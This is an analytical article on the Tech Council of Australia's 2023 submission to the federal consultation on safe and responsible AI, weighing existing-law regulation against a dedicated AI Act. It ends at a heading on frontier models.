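# The Tech Council of Australia's 2023 submission on safe and responsible AI

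## The 2023 consultation and the Tech Council

The Tech Council of Australia, the main association of the country's technology companies, advised the Australian Government in 2023 against passing a single AI Act or creating a single AI regulator. The council wanted the government to rely on existing laws and regulators, with a new expert body to advise the regulators, according to InnovationAus' *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act*.

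On 1 June 2023, Australia's federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened a public consultation with a discussion paper called *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. ChatGPT had been available for about six months, and the department cited the chatbot as evidence of how fast AI was growing in power and popularity. Australia had no statute written for AI, but it had a voluntary AI Ethics Framework, a set of principles from 2019 that the government had tested with large companies, including the Commonwealth Bank, Telstra and Microsoft.

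Ed Husic, then the minister for industry and science, launched the paper alongside a report on generative AI from the National Science and Technology Council. In his media release, *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic said that Australia already had some safeguards and it was time to consider whether they were fit for purpose.

The department first set an eight-week deadline of 26 July, then extended it to 4 August. Accounts of the consultation use both dates, but the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (January 2024) gives the later one as the official close. More than 500 submissions came in, and they were online by late September, as the Copyright Agency noted in *Submissions on Safe and Responsible AI available online* (2023). They came from members of the public, advocacy groups, universities, companies, law firms, health organisations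 and government agencies. The law firm HSF Kramer (2023), which reviewed the responses that November, remarked on how many AI companies had taken part and how far their views diverged.

### What the department asked

The department wanted to identify harms from AI that Australian law and practice did not yet cover. It used "governance" to mean voluntary tools and industry practice as well as legislation. The Australian Government's summary of the paper lists the labour market, national security, intellectual property and purely military uses as outside its scope, though technologies with both military and civilian uses were included. The Tech Council still raised copyright in its submission.

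The department's survey of existing law distinguished between general and sector-specific laws, a distinction that recurs throughout the debate. *An AI balancing act* (Mellis and Thomas, 2023) explains it with examples. General laws apply to AI whenever a use falls within their terms. A developer who trains a system on personal information must comply with the Privacy Act 1988, and a company that sells an AI product to consumers must comply with the Australian Consumer Law. Sector-specific laws cover only one field, such as the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989, which applies to developers whose software works as a medical device.

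Changes to some of this law were already under consideration. A review of the Privacy Act had proposed that organisations disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023) records that the department also described possible new powers for the communications regulator over online misinformation. The government said its survey did not analyse in depth every law that applies to AI, so much of the work of finding the gaps fell to the people who replied.

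They had 20 questions to work from, which Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* sets out in full. The department asked:

- which risks existing regulation misses, and what action might reduce them
- how to coordinate AI governance across government
- whether public bodies and private companies need different rules
- when a general solution works better than one written for a specific technology
- where transparency matters most, and whether to make it compulsory
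- whether to ban any high-risk uses outright, and what a ban would do to trade

Seven of the 20 questions dealt with the risk-based approach, a form of regulation in which obligations increase with the harm that a use of AI could cause. The department asked whether respondents supported this approach, what it should contain, how it could apply to general-purpose systems such as large language models, and whether it should be voluntary or mandatory. It also asked whether the duties should fall on developers, who build a system, or deployers, who put it to use.

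None of the 20 consultation questions was directly about whether Australia should have an AI Act or an AI regulator. Respondents could raise either issue in answering the questions on gaps, coordination and mandatory rules, and many readers thought the real subject was the choice of statute. King & Wood Mallesons' *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, a briefing for the law firm's clients, bluntly presented the choice as one between a dedicated AI law and laws of general application.

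The paper listed many more possible measures than those two options. In a companion article under the same title, Mellis and Thomas (2023) go through them, from voluntary to compulsory. Industry could write its own codes. Parliament could give such a code legal force, with penalties, which Australians call co-regulation. The government could adopt technical standards, let companies experiment under supervision in "regulatory sandboxes", amend existing Acts, write a new one, or ban particular applications. A measure could also start out voluntary and become law later.

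### The draft risk tiers

The paper's most concrete part was a possible scheme for sorting uses of AI by risk. An organisation would assign its planned use to one of three tiers, and the tier would determine its duties. The table combines the accounts by King & Wood Mallesons and Sidley.

| Tier | Criterion | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor impacts that are limited, reversible or brief | An email spam filter | Basic self-assessment, a general explanation, user training, internal monitoring and records |
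| Medium | High impacts that are ongoing and difficult to reverse | A preliminary check of a business loan applicant's creditworthiness | Comprehensive self-assessment, plain-language notices, meaningful human involvement, recurring training |
| High | Very high impacts that are systemic, irreversible or perpetual | A surgical robot, or real-time decisions in a self-driving car | Impact assessment with peer review by outside experts, published explanations, external audits |

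The lowest and highest levels of the scheme differ mainly in who does the checking. A company with a spam filter could do nearly everything in-house. It would complete a short self-assessment, explain the system in general terms, train the people who use it and keep some records. A hospital with a surgical robot would need outsiders to review its impact assessment and later audit the system.

The risk tiers apply to uses, so one technology can appear in several. In the department's examples, a chatbot that directs shoppers to the right service desk was low risk, while one that directs people to emergency services was medium risk. Sidley's lawyers thought even a chatbot that only routes people might count as high risk in a medical setting, where it could discriminate against vulnerable patients.

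This is sensible enough for a finished product but harder to apply to a model with no single use. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Calculated risk* (2023) noted that many AI products run on the same underlying model, and warned lawmakers about duplicate or inconsistent duties along the chain. The department had not settled the issue and made it one of the 20 questions.

The criteria combine the size of an impact with its permanence, as if the two always rose together, so some harms fit none of the three descriptions. Suppose an agency's software wrongly stops a family's welfare payments for three months, and the agency then repays everything. The harm is too serious to be minor, but it is neither ongoing nor irreversible. The criteria also omit likelihood, which most risk assessments in other fields weigh alongside severity.

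According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth, the department conceded that requiring human sign-off could be too burdensome where a system makes decisions at scale. This is a large concession, since scale is often the reason for using AI.

### A risk-based approach and an AI Act

Corrs Chambers Westgarth described the draft scheme as modelled on the European Union's AI Act. That Act was itself unfinished. The European Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023, two weeks into the Australian consultation, and still had to negotiate a final text with the EU's member governments and the European Commission, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin told its readers. (King & Wood Mallesons wrote of the Act as already passed, which was premature.)

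The European draft had four levels of risk: minimal, limited, high and unacceptable. Minimal-risk systems would carry no obligations, and the Act would ban systems at the unacceptable level, such as social scoring by governments. Late in the drafting, legislators also added a duty for generative AI companies to disclose the copyright works in their training data. The Australian scheme had no prohibited tier because the department had left the question of bans open for public comment.

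An AI Act here means a single statute written for AI that applies across the economy. The EU's draft was both an AI Act and risk-based, but these are separate features. A risk-based approach sets how strict the rules are according to potential harm, whichever legal instrument contains them. A government can therefore grade its rules by risk and write them into existing statutes, or issue them as guidance without any statute.

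The United Kingdom was proposing something close to that in 2023. Its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, involved no AI-specific law at the outset. Existing regulators would apply five principles to AI within the frameworks they already ran. Corrs Chambers Westgarth classed this as a "technological neutrality" model and placed the risk-based approach between it and China's more prescriptive rules, as a "Goldilocks" option. That ordering is misleading, because the British proposal was about where the rules would come from, while the EU's tiers were about how strict they would be. The Tech Council of Australia's October 2023 submission to a state parliamentary inquiry, *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales*, instead listed the British approach, Singapore's voluntary framework and the EU's AI Act together as risk-based. Under the council's grouping,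 a respondent could favour a risk-based approach and either support or oppose an AI Act.

Technology-neutral law governs conduct or outcomes whatever technology someone uses. For example, a landlord who turns away tenants because of their race breaks discrimination law whether the landlord reads the applications or uses software to rank them. Technology-specific law is written for a particular technology, and it need not be a general AI Act. China had rules for the technology behind deepfakes and was drafting others for generative AI, each aimed at one kind of system.

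A sector regulator oversees one field, including the AI used in it. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical products, had already published guidance on software that works as a medical device. The choice between existing regulators and a new AI regulator is separate from what the law should require. For example, Parliament could pass an AI Act and leave enforcement to existing regulators.

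Ex-ante rules are duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as testing a system before its release. Mellis and Thomas mention a regulatory framework proposed in the United States Senate in April 2023, under which independent experts would test AI technologies before release and users could see the results. Under much consumer law, by contrast, a court or regulator usually steps in after a company has misled someone. Australia has long had some ex-ante rules without an AI Act. For example, a manufacturer generally needs to get a medical device onto the national register before selling it, whether or not the device contains AI. Critics of existing law often want more ex-ante rules, and an AI Act is an obvious place for them.

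Someone who says "build on existing law" may still want a new statute. For example, the Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, later argued in its *HTI submission DISR mandatory guardrails proposals paper* (2024) that new legislation on high-risk AI should build on existing laws and enforcement mechanisms.

### The Tech Council in 2023

The Tech Council was the technology sector's "peak body", the Australian term for an association that represents a whole industry to government. In October 2023 it had more than 160 member companies, including Google and Microsoft, in business and consumer software, telecommunications, financial technology, venture capital and digital platforms. Some members built AI products, others deployed them, and several venture funds had invested in AI companies. The council said the sector contributed $167 billion a year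 to the economy and employed more than 935,000 people.

The Tech Council's members would have to comply with whatever rules the government chose, and they stood to gain from wider use of AI. The council's preferred estimate that year, that generative AI could add between $45 billion and $115 billion a year to the economy by 2030, came from a report it had produced with Microsoft. These interests are a reason for more caution about its forecasts of lost investment, but they don't refute its legal argument, which rests on what Australian statutes already cover.

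The council was also more involved in the policy discussion than an ordinary lobby group might be. It was a partner in the Responsible AI Network, run by the government-funded National AI Centre, and sat on the expert reference group for the Human Technology Institute's project on the future of AI regulation.

Kate Pounder, chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, responded in a council statement on the day the discussion paper came out. She called it "a common misconception that AI in Australia is unregulated" and cited privacy, anti-discrimination, consumer protection, intellectual property, and work health and safety laws. She welcomed Husic's plan to assess how well existing law was working before deciding what to reform, and asked that any intervention be proportionate and risk-based. While submissions were still coming in, she said in iTnews' *What gaps need to be addressed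 for AI regulation* that developers and users needed to be reminded that these laws existed.

On 1 June, Pounder said it was time to start discussing whether Australia needed stronger governance regimes, citing certainty for investors as well as consumer protection. She took no position on an AI Act or a dedicated regulator, but the council's submission later opposed both.

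## The Tech Council's case for existing laws and regulators

In its submission to the federal consultation, the Tech Council agreed that Australia needed new "guardrails and regulations" for AI but called a single AI Act "counter productive". These quotations come from InnovationAus, because a search did not find the submission's full text. The council reused several passages in its October 2023 submission to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry, where it explained its reasoning more fully.

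### The argument against an AI Act

The Tech Council of Australia began with the laws that already apply to AI. In the New South Wales submission, the council added competition law, defamation law and company directors' duties under the Corporations Act to the laws Pounder had named in June. Specialist regulators set further rules in riskier fields, such as medical products, financial services and food.

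Participants in a 2024 symposium for regulators took a similar view. According to the Human Technology Institute's *Insight Summary ASICxUTS AI Regulators Symposium* (2024), enforcing existing laws effectively can address many of the harms from AI, although the legislation has clear gaps.

The council next argued that the risk of AI depends on its use. In the New South Wales submission, it contrasted software for a company's internal operations with software for surgery or policing. It also pointed out that one company can build a system for a good purpose and another can deploy it irresponsibly. It concluded from this that a "one-size fits all approach won't work". That doesn't quite follow, because a single Act can set different duties for different uses, as the EU's draft did.

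The council's objection to an extra layer of law is more practical. A bank that uses AI to assess loans already has to comply with financial services, privacy and discrimination law. An AI Act with its own definitions and paperwork could repeat some of those duties and contradict others. The council said in its submission that this "could add further regulatory complexity and confusion". The amount of confusion would depend on the drafting, since Parliament could exempt companies that already meet an equivalent sector rule.

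The council warned that further AI regulation would risk driving capability and investment offshore if combined with more restrictive rules in areas such as copyright. The combination matters because the two kinds of rule affect companies differently. A developer can avoid Australian limits on copying by training its model in another country. A safety duty on products sold in Australia would still apply if the developer moved its office, although it might respond by delaying a launch or skipping a small market.

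As evidence, the council said in its New South Wales submission that Australia attracted only 0.3% of global venture capital investment from 2017 to 2021. Australia had no AI Act in those years, so something else must have kept the figure low.

The council also opposed a single AI regulator, saying it would be out of step with how the government regulates other fields and could cause "siloed expertise and capability loss across government and regulators". The worry is plausible, because few people understand both machine learning and medical devices, and a new agency would probably hire some of them away from the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA). Other agencies might then leave AI to the new regulator and never learn to deal with it.

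But Australia does have regulators that work across the economy. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which the council cited approvingly for its work on product safety, enforces consumer law in nearly every industry. The objection would also apply much less to an AI Commissioner who only advised and coordinated other agencies.

### The manufacturing analogy

In both documents the council compared AI to manufacturing. Factories make products with very different dangers, and Australia has never had a Manufacturing Act. Food authorities regulate tinned soup, the TGA regulates pacemakers, and the consumer regulator handles unsafe toys. Technical rules strict enough for a pacemaker would be far too strict for a toy.

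The variety of AI's uses is a good argument against uniform technical requirements, but a weaker one against a single statute. The Privacy Act applies to banks, private hospitals and supermarkets, and the Australian Consumer Law applies to airlines and hairdressers. Work health and safety laws apply to both mines and offices because they set a general duty. An employer must do what is reasonably practicable to keep workers safe, which means far more in a mine than in an office. The council relied on these same laws as proof that AI is already regulated, so it can't also maintain that one Act must fail wherever uses vary.

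The council could reply that each of these laws covers a kind of harm or conduct, whereas an AI Act would single out a method. If two employers rejected the same applicant for the same unlawful reason, only the one that used software would face the additional duties. This is a better argument than the one about manufacturing, and it shifts the dispute to whether AI causes or conceals harms in ways that older laws handle badly.

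Australia has also legislated for a specific technology before, in the Gene Technology Act 2000. One national regulator oversees work with genetically modified organisms in both medicine and agriculture, while other agencies still assess the resulting medicines and foods.

The comparison is weaker still for general-purpose models. A manufacturer can test the steel it buys against a specification, but a company that builds a customer-service tool on another firm's language model usually can't inspect the model's training data, although it can test the tool on its own cases. A flaw in the model may appear in thousands of products across many industries, and no sector regulator is mainly concerned with the model's developer.

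### A diagnostic tool under the Therapeutic Goods Administration

The council's best example is the TGA's guidance on software-based medical devices, which it cited in its New South Wales submission as a sign that regulators were already clarifying their rules for AI.

The rules for an app that uses machine learning depend on what the app is for. An app that diagnoses melanoma from phone photographs, one of the examples in Mallesons' *New TGA guidance on the regulation of AI-based software medical devices* (2026), is a medical device because it diagnoses a disease, while an app that uses similar image recognition to sort holiday photos is not.

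The app's class then depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. According to *Software & AI*, an unofficial guide to the rules, software belongs in Class III if an error could lead to death or severe deterioration. It drops one class if it only makes a recommendation to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgement. A missed melanoma can kill, so an app that gives its results directly to patients would probably be in Class III, while a version that advises a dermatologist would probably be in Class IIb.

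The company must also have the app's safety and performance assessed before registering it for sale, and the TGA can keep reviewing the app afterwards and require corrections. Pounder later told SmartCompany that regulators in fields such as health and finance had "been dealing with these kinds of questions for a long time".

The TGA reviewed the arrangement in 2024. In *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it judged its legislation "largely appropriate" for AI but reported several problems, including with digital scribes, which write up a doctor's consultation notes. Developers say that scribes only summarise and so are not medical devices. Users told the agency that scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments beyond those the doctor has stated, which would make them medical devices. Clinics were using them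 without any assessment of their safety or performance, and the TGA concluded that companies were potentially supplying them in breach of the Act.

The statute also caused confusion by placing duties on a "manufacturer" and a "sponsor", the company answerable for supplying a device in Australia. Software developers told the TGA that they didn't recognise the term "manufacturer", and people were unsure who the sponsor is when an overseas company supplies software through a platform hosted by an Australian one. The TGA also wanted further review of who should be liable when an AI system's output amounts to an offence and the person who deployed it did not know.

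Even a well-run sector regulator covers only part of the risk. According to the TGA's *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (2026), the agency does not regulate clinical practice, and it regulates privacy only where it affects a device's safety or performance. The melanoma app's users therefore also depend on the privacy regulator and the bodies that oversee doctors.

On balance, the TGA's experience supports the council. A regulator with technical staff looked for gaps, found them and began to fix them, including by issuing new guidance in February 2026. Williams, Teague and colleagues (2026) add in *Healthcare software* that the agency has made medical software an enforcement priority for 2026 and 2027. But many uses of AI have no equivalent of the TGA. For example, a company does not need a specialist agency's approval to sell software that ranks job applicants.

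### The gaps the council conceded

The council did not claim that existing law was complete. In the New South Wales submission it conceded several "important gaps":

- Regulators had not made clear how existing laws apply to AI or how they would enforce them.
- Responsibility was unclear along the supply chain, from data suppliers and developers to deployers and end users.
- Australia had no model for coordinating AI regulation and policy, so agencies risked making inconsistent demands.
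- Privacy and copyright law had fallen behind international norms.
- The public sector arguably lagged behind private companies in responsible AI practices.

Pounder was blunter about privacy in her interview with iTnews, saying that Australia had not properly updated its Privacy Act in years and that it was hard to expect good outcomes from AI without a sound data and privacy regime. She also accepted that AI had created uses that the drafters of existing laws never really contemplated.

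These are large concessions. Regulators can publish guidance to clarify what a law means, but they can't use it to reassign liability, because guidance can only explain duties that Parliament or the courts have already created. Suppose an employer buys a recruitment tool built on another company's model, and the tool marks down women who have taken parental leave. A rejected applicant may have a claim against the employer, but the employer may have no way to find out what went wrong inside the model. It would take a change in the law to oblige the developer to help.

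The council proposed "targeted review and reform" where there are genuine gaps in existing law. That could work, and an amendment to discrimination law would suit discrimination cases better than a clause written for every use of AI. However, lawmakers might then have to solve much the same supply-chain problem again in privacy law, consumer law and the therapeutic goods legislation. The case for a common AI statute is strongest for problems that recur across several laws in this way.

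### The council's alternative

The main institution the council proposed was an expert body with members from technical, legal, academic and industry backgrounds. In the submission, it said the body could be temporary or ongoing. The experts would help individual regulators build their AI skills and work out how existing laws apply. In the New South Wales submission, the council also gave them a coordinating role and cited the United Kingdom as a precedent. The body would ease the shortage of expertise without moving powers to a new agency, but regulators would still need the money and the will to act on its advice.

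The council looked to international standards for the detail of good practice. It named several in the New South Wales submission, including ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risk. Australia's market is small, so its technology companies have to sell abroad, and a common standard saves them from redesigning a product for each country. The council also considered standards easier to update than legislation. But standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Concern for exporters could also favour rules close to the EU's, since companies that sell in Europe would have to meet those anyway.

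The council also recommended that the federal government look to New South Wales's AI assurance model and its chief data scientist as a "possible model to expand nationally". The state's AI Assurance Framework took effect in 2022 and supports a set of mandatory ethical principles for agencies that develop AI projects. The choice is slightly surprising for an opponent of technology-specific regulation, because the framework is specific to AI and agencies use it before harm occurs. It also governs only the state's own projects, so a national version in the same form would not cover private companies.

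In the submission, the council wanted regulators to focus on higher-risk uses, such as facial recognition and public-facing government services. In its New South Wales submission, it added critical infrastructure, national defence and security to these uses. It also asked there that small experiments in controlled settings not require heavy risk-management processes. The council opposed "wide-scale blanket bans or moratoria", a phrase that leaves room for narrow bans.

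Facial recognition is hard to regulate by sector because shops, stadiums and police forces can all use it, and no sector regulator oversees all of them. The most relevant general law is privacy law, which the council considered out of date.

### Copyright

In its submission, the council complained that existing copyright law might be too strict. It described Australia's regime as "amongst the most stringent in the world" and said it was unclear how the regime applied to generative AI. Developers normally copy very large numbers of works to train a model. Google, a council member, had already argued that Australia was stifling innovation by not giving technology companies an exception for mining websites. The council itself asked for more detailed consultation on whether reform was needed.

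The Tech Council gave two main reasons. Uncertainty could discourage companies from training models or investing in Australia, and developers might leave Australian culture, language and values out of their systems. In the iTnews interview, Pounder also argued on fairness grounds that the law should not block access to diverse training data, because a model needs it to represent people well. She said that copyright is based on scarcity and the need to reward production, and that AI has almost reversed those economics.

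Members that train models had a direct financial interest in a broad copyright exception. It would let them use works without negotiating or paying for licences, and writers and artists would lose that possible income. Licensing would also address some of the cultural argument, because a developer that wants Australian novels in its training data can pay for them. The council's better point is that a global developer might not bother to license them for a market of Australia's size.

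The New South Wales committee took the opposite position in July 2024, recommending that the state press the federal government to better protect creative workers' copyright, according to the Copyright Agency's *NSW Parliamentary report on Artificial intelligence in New South Wales* (2024).

The council counted intellectual property law among the existing safeguards on AI, but it also wanted the government to consider whether the same law was holding AI back.

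### The $45 billion to $115 billion forecast

The council repeated its generative AI forecast in the New South Wales submission. *Australia's Generative AI opportunity* (2023), by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, describes the forecast's method.

The researchers started with O\*NET, a United States database of the tasks in each occupation, and matched it to the Australian workforce. They excluded physical tasks and others that do not involve language. They then asked whether each remaining task needed human contact, was non-routine or poorly defined, or required a person by law, ethics or convention. They classed a task as one that AI could automate if none of these applied, and as one that AI could assist a worker with if only one did. If two or more applied, they assumed no benefit. Human reviewers and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, both sorted the tasks. On average, 22%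 of working hours fell into the automatable group and another 22% into the assisted group.

Automation raises output only if workers put the freed time to use. For each occupation the researchers calculated:

increase in output per hour = *xt* / (1 − *x*(1 − *t*))

Here *x* is the share of hours automated and *t* is the share of those hours that moves to other tasks. If AI automates 10% of a job and 90% of that time goes to other work, output per hour rises by about 9%. The researchers assumed that *t* would be lowest in the most exposed jobs, such as telemarketing, and would average 93% across the economy.

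They valued assisted hours separately, adding a 20% wage premium for better work. For new products, they estimated the global market for generative AI software and gave Australia a share based on its having 2.3% of the world's technology "unicorns" (highly valued start-ups). Productivity gains made up about 70% of the total, quality gains 20% and new products 10%.

Finally, the researchers estimated how much of this potential businesses would use by 2030. They fitted an S-shaped curve to Australia's adoption of the internet and asked which year on that curve the end of 2023 would resemble.

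| Scenario | Comparable year for the internet | Share of potential in use by 2030 | Annual value in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1987 | 13% | $45 billion |
| Medium | 1990 | 21% | $75 billion |
| Fast | 1993 | 33% | $115 billion |

In every scenario, each percentage point of adoption is worth about $3.5 billion. The published range therefore reflects uncertainty about adoption and almost none about the wage premium, how tasks were sorted or how freed time is reused. A second method, from the economists Brynjolfsson, Baily and Korinek, gave a similar figure for the medium scenario, $85 billion. The researchers also made some cautious choices, such as holding AI at roughly its 2023 capability and leaving out image generation. The council told the New South Wales inquiry in March 2024 that the research had not been peer reviewed.

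The industry kept using the figure in its lobbying. In 2025 OpenAI also promoted an estimate of $115 billion a year by 2030 in a policy blueprint for Australia. The University of Sydney's *Big tech says AI could boost economy* (2025) notes that the company had by then hired Pounder as its local policy liaison.

A more basic limitation of the forecast as evidence against an AI Act is that the researchers never compared adoption under an Act with adoption under existing law, so they did not estimate what an Act would cost. They cited research in which only a third of Australians trusted AI, and they listed a lack of trust among the barriers to adoption. If stricter rules made people more willing to use AI, they could increase the economic gain. Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia even advised the government to identify gaps in existing law before deciding whether generative AI needed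 its own regulation.

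## The case for new AI law, and where the two sides disagreed

The most developed case for an Australian AI Act came from people who agreed with much of the Tech Council's reasoning. Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023), in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, set out the position of the Human Technology Institute, whose expert reference group included the council. They recommended an AI Act, but they wanted technology-neutral law to be the default, opposed putting every duty on AI into one statute, and advised the government not to copy the EU's draft.

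### An AI Act as a framework

Davis and colleagues proposed that the government first establish how existing laws apply to AI, then fill any gaps with technology-neutral law where it could. If the problem was weak enforcement, the government would address it with regulators and courts. Parliament would write rules for a particular technology only where these steps were not enough, as the institute thought was the case for facial recognition.

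The Tech Council could have agreed with most of that, but Davis and colleagues were less confident that the work would happen on its own. The competition regulator, the Human Rights Commission and the Attorney-General's Department had all recently recommended relevant reforms, and the government had not formally responded to most of them.

They also counted more than missing laws as gaps. For example, a regulator might lack the power to demand information about how a system works, or a penalty might be too small to deter a company whose software breaks the law thousands of times. They wanted a legal gap analysis that focused on areas of serious risk and public concern, because reviewing every law would take too long to be useful.

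Their AI Act would have four jobs:

- carry the overdue amendments to other statutes
- define shared terms, such as what counts as "reasons" for a decision made with AI
- create an independent AI Commissioner
- let the minister issue and update an assurance framework for private companies

Only the assurance framework would clearly put new duties on business. It was modelled on the New South Wales framework, which the Tech Council wanted to expand nationally. In New South Wales, agencies assess their own smaller AI projects, and an outside committee reviews those worth more than $5 million.

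The council's manufacturing analogy hardly applies to an Act like this, which sets no uniform technical requirements. Parliament could do each of the four jobs separately, which is a better objection, but the unanswered reviews suggest that it might not get round to them.

### Consumer advocates and self-regulation

The consumer group CHOICE wanted a much stronger statute. Its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023) called for an economy-wide Act that would ban some uses and require AI systems to be safe, fair, reliable, transparent and accountable. It warned that sector rules might not adequately cover newer fields, such as health and financial technology. It also saw a risk that businesses in general would design their practices to fall outside those rules.

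It also asked for a general safety duty in the Australian Consumer Law, which would require companies to keep unsafe products off the market whether or not the products contained AI. That duty would achieve part of what CHOICE wanted from an AI Act.

CHOICE said that businesses using AI should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Reset.Tech Australia, a policy group concerned with technology and democracy, had evidence about self-regulation from online safety. According to its *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023), the eSafety Commissioner sent back the industry's draft safety codes as too weak. The commissioner accepted six on the second attempt, rejected two for good and began writing replacements. Only eight platforms, not including Telegram, had joined a voluntary code on misinformation.

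The online safety record is good evidence against letting companies write their own rules. It is weaker evidence against the Tech Council's main proposal, which was for regulators to enforce laws that already bind companies. But the council also relied on voluntary standards and companies' own risk assessments for much of the detail, and the record is a real problem for that part of its position.

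### The positions in between

The disagreement was not simply between industry and its critics. The Law Council of Australia, the legal profession's national body, asked in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* for a "strengthened and precautionary approach" wherever existing law proved insufficient. It wanted Parliament to expand current Acts and pass new targeted ones where necessary, but it opposed a comprehensive AI Act.

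Industry groups also disagreed with each other. In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023), the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, defended existing law more firmly than the Tech Council did. It held that current laws already dealt with generative AI's training data, users' requests and outputs, and that what Australia lacked was guidance. The Tech Council had conceded gaps in accountability, privacy and copyright. It also cited the Therapeutic Goods Administration's software guidance as progress on AI, but the Business Council said the agency had explicitly left AI out of that guidance.

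The bank NAB took a position close to the Law Council's. According to HSF Kramer, NAB accepted AI-specific rules for material risks that existing law missed, provided the rules only closed that gap.

Some academic critics of existing law were also wary of an AI statute. *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (Weatherall, Cellard and colleagues, 2023), written for a national research centre on automated decision-making, cited Robodebt, the government scheme that unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients. Robodebt ran on simple, decades-old automation, so a law about AI would have missed it. Rules that depend on the label "AI" also give companies a reason to argue that their products are something else. Weatherall and colleagues wanted duties before release and stronger remedies, but they wanted these to cover harmful decisions and conduct generally,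 whether or not AI was involved.

### Preventing harm or remedying it

Existing law can punish a company for what its software does. Davis and colleagues cite the case against Trivago, a hotel comparison website that claimed to help people find the cheapest rates. Its algorithm gave significant weight to the booking sites that paid Trivago the highest fees. The Federal Court found that Trivago had misled its customers, and the company paid $44.7 million in penalties. The case succeeded without an AI Act, but customers had already overpaid by $38 million.

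Weatherall and colleagues argued that AI's speed and scale justify duties that apply before harm occurs, because one faulty system can harm many people before any court hears of it. They were equally worried about enforcement, since a company that failed to reduce a risk often faced very few consequences in Australia. In 2023 people could not sue directly under the Privacy Act. They generally had to complain to the company and then to the privacy regulator, which might decline to investigate. Federal discrimination complaints began at the Human Rights Commission. Both bodies rely heavily on mediation, which may compensate one person without stopping the system or setting a court precedent.

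The Tech Council responded that some existing law is already preventive, such as the law on medical devices. It also listed companies' risk assessments before and after release among the existing safeguards. This argument is harder to make for recruitment software, because no specialist agency approves it.

### A tool that screens job applicants

The recruitment tool that marks down women who have taken parental leave is a good test of both sides' arguments. Suppose it scores CVs and has learned to score applicants lower for breaks in employment, though nobody designed it to penalise these women. The employer sees only a score, and the vendor built the tool on another company's model.

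Several laws apply. The Sex Discrimination Act covers unreasonable requirements that disadvantage women, even unintentionally. The Fair Work Act protects job applicants as well as employees. It requires the employer to prove that it did not act for a prohibited reason, though an employer that didn't know about the pattern might be able to do so. Privacy law covers how a larger employer handles the CVs. If the vendor falsely advertised the tool as unbiased, it may have broken consumer law. The Tech Council is therefore right that this case needs no new prohibition.

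This kind of harm is hard to detect. A rejected applicant may not know that software scored her, and she can't see a pattern from one CV. The employer has thousands of CVs but little reason to look for evidence of its own liability. The vendor could test the tool if someone asked it to. Even an applicant who suspects that the software harmed her may be unable to prove it because, as Weatherall and colleagues note, an AI system can produce a harmful result once and not repeat it.

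According to a 2025 Australian study, candidates interviewed by AI recruiters may face discrimination. That year Lorraine Finlay, the human rights commissioner, called for bias testing, audits and human review. Her commission has consistently supported an AI Act.

An ex-ante duty would shift responsibility for detecting bias to the companies that hold the data. Before using the tool, the vendor or employer would compare scores for similarly qualified men and women, correct any disparity and keep a record. They would repeat the test whenever the underlying model changed. Notifying applicants would also help, because people don't challenge a system they don't know about.

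This would cost money, and a small employer would find it harder to afford than a bank would. The Business Council of Australia raised a less obvious problem. To test for bias against people with a disability, for example, a company may need sensitive data that privacy law restricts, and holding more of it makes a breach more damaging. In the parental leave case, testers can avoid this problem by submitting invented CVs that are identical except for the break. This method is harder to use for traits that show up in many indirect ways.

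Parliament could create the duty without an AI Act by adding an explicit testing requirement to employers' existing duty under the Sex Discrimination Act. Since December 2022, that Act has required employers to take reasonable and proportionate measures to eliminate sex discrimination at work. A year later, the Human Rights Commission gained the power to investigate suspected breaches. But the commission would still need reasonable grounds for suspicion, and an employer's duty does not oblige the developer of the underlying model to help.

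Researchers could settle much of this by sending matched CVs through the screening tools on the Australian market. If many of the tools were biased but regulators had received few complaints, that would be strong evidence that remedies alone don't work. Researchers could then check whether tools that vendors had tested before release were less biased.

### Who rates the risk

Under the department's draft scheme, an organisation would choose the risk tier for its own system. Reset.Tech Australia thought this created a perverse incentive to choose a low tier. The vendor of the screening tool, for example, could avoid an outside audit by describing its product as a sorting aid. Reset.Tech wanted legislators or regulators to write strict criteria and to treat some uses as high risk in every case.

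Weatherall and colleagues warned that the EU's fixed categories could also burden harmless systems that fall in a high-risk field. For example, software that helps process exam results may not need the close scrutiny that software assigning the grades does. They suggested that the law name certain uses as higher risk by default and let a company argue for a lower rating in a written assessment. A designated person would sign the assessment, and the company would keep it for a possible audit. This seems the best of the proposals, because it uses what the company knows but allows auditors to check its conclusion.

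The Gradient Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety and ethics, objected to the tiers themselves. McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023), in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, argued that risk does not come in a single quantity. A system can be very likely to discriminate and very unlikely to spread misinformation, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other. A preset list of duties for each tier would therefore miss some dangers and impose pointless work elsewhere. For the uses of AI, McCalman and colleagues preferred existing sector and general law, updated where necessary. (Kimberlee Weatherall contributed to this submission as well as leading the research centre's, so their agreement on this point is not entirely independent.)

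The Tech Council supported a risk-based approach and wanted regulators to concentrate on higher-risk uses. Under this approach, a sector regulator, where one exists, could correct a company's risk rating.

New South Wales could provide evidence on the incentive problem if independent reviewers re-rated a sample of self-assessed projects without seeing the original ratings. If agencies' mistakes mostly made projects look safer, that would support Reset.Tech's argument, and companies with money at stake would probably do worse. If the mistakes ran in both directions, the criteria would be more likely to be the cause.

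### Frontier models

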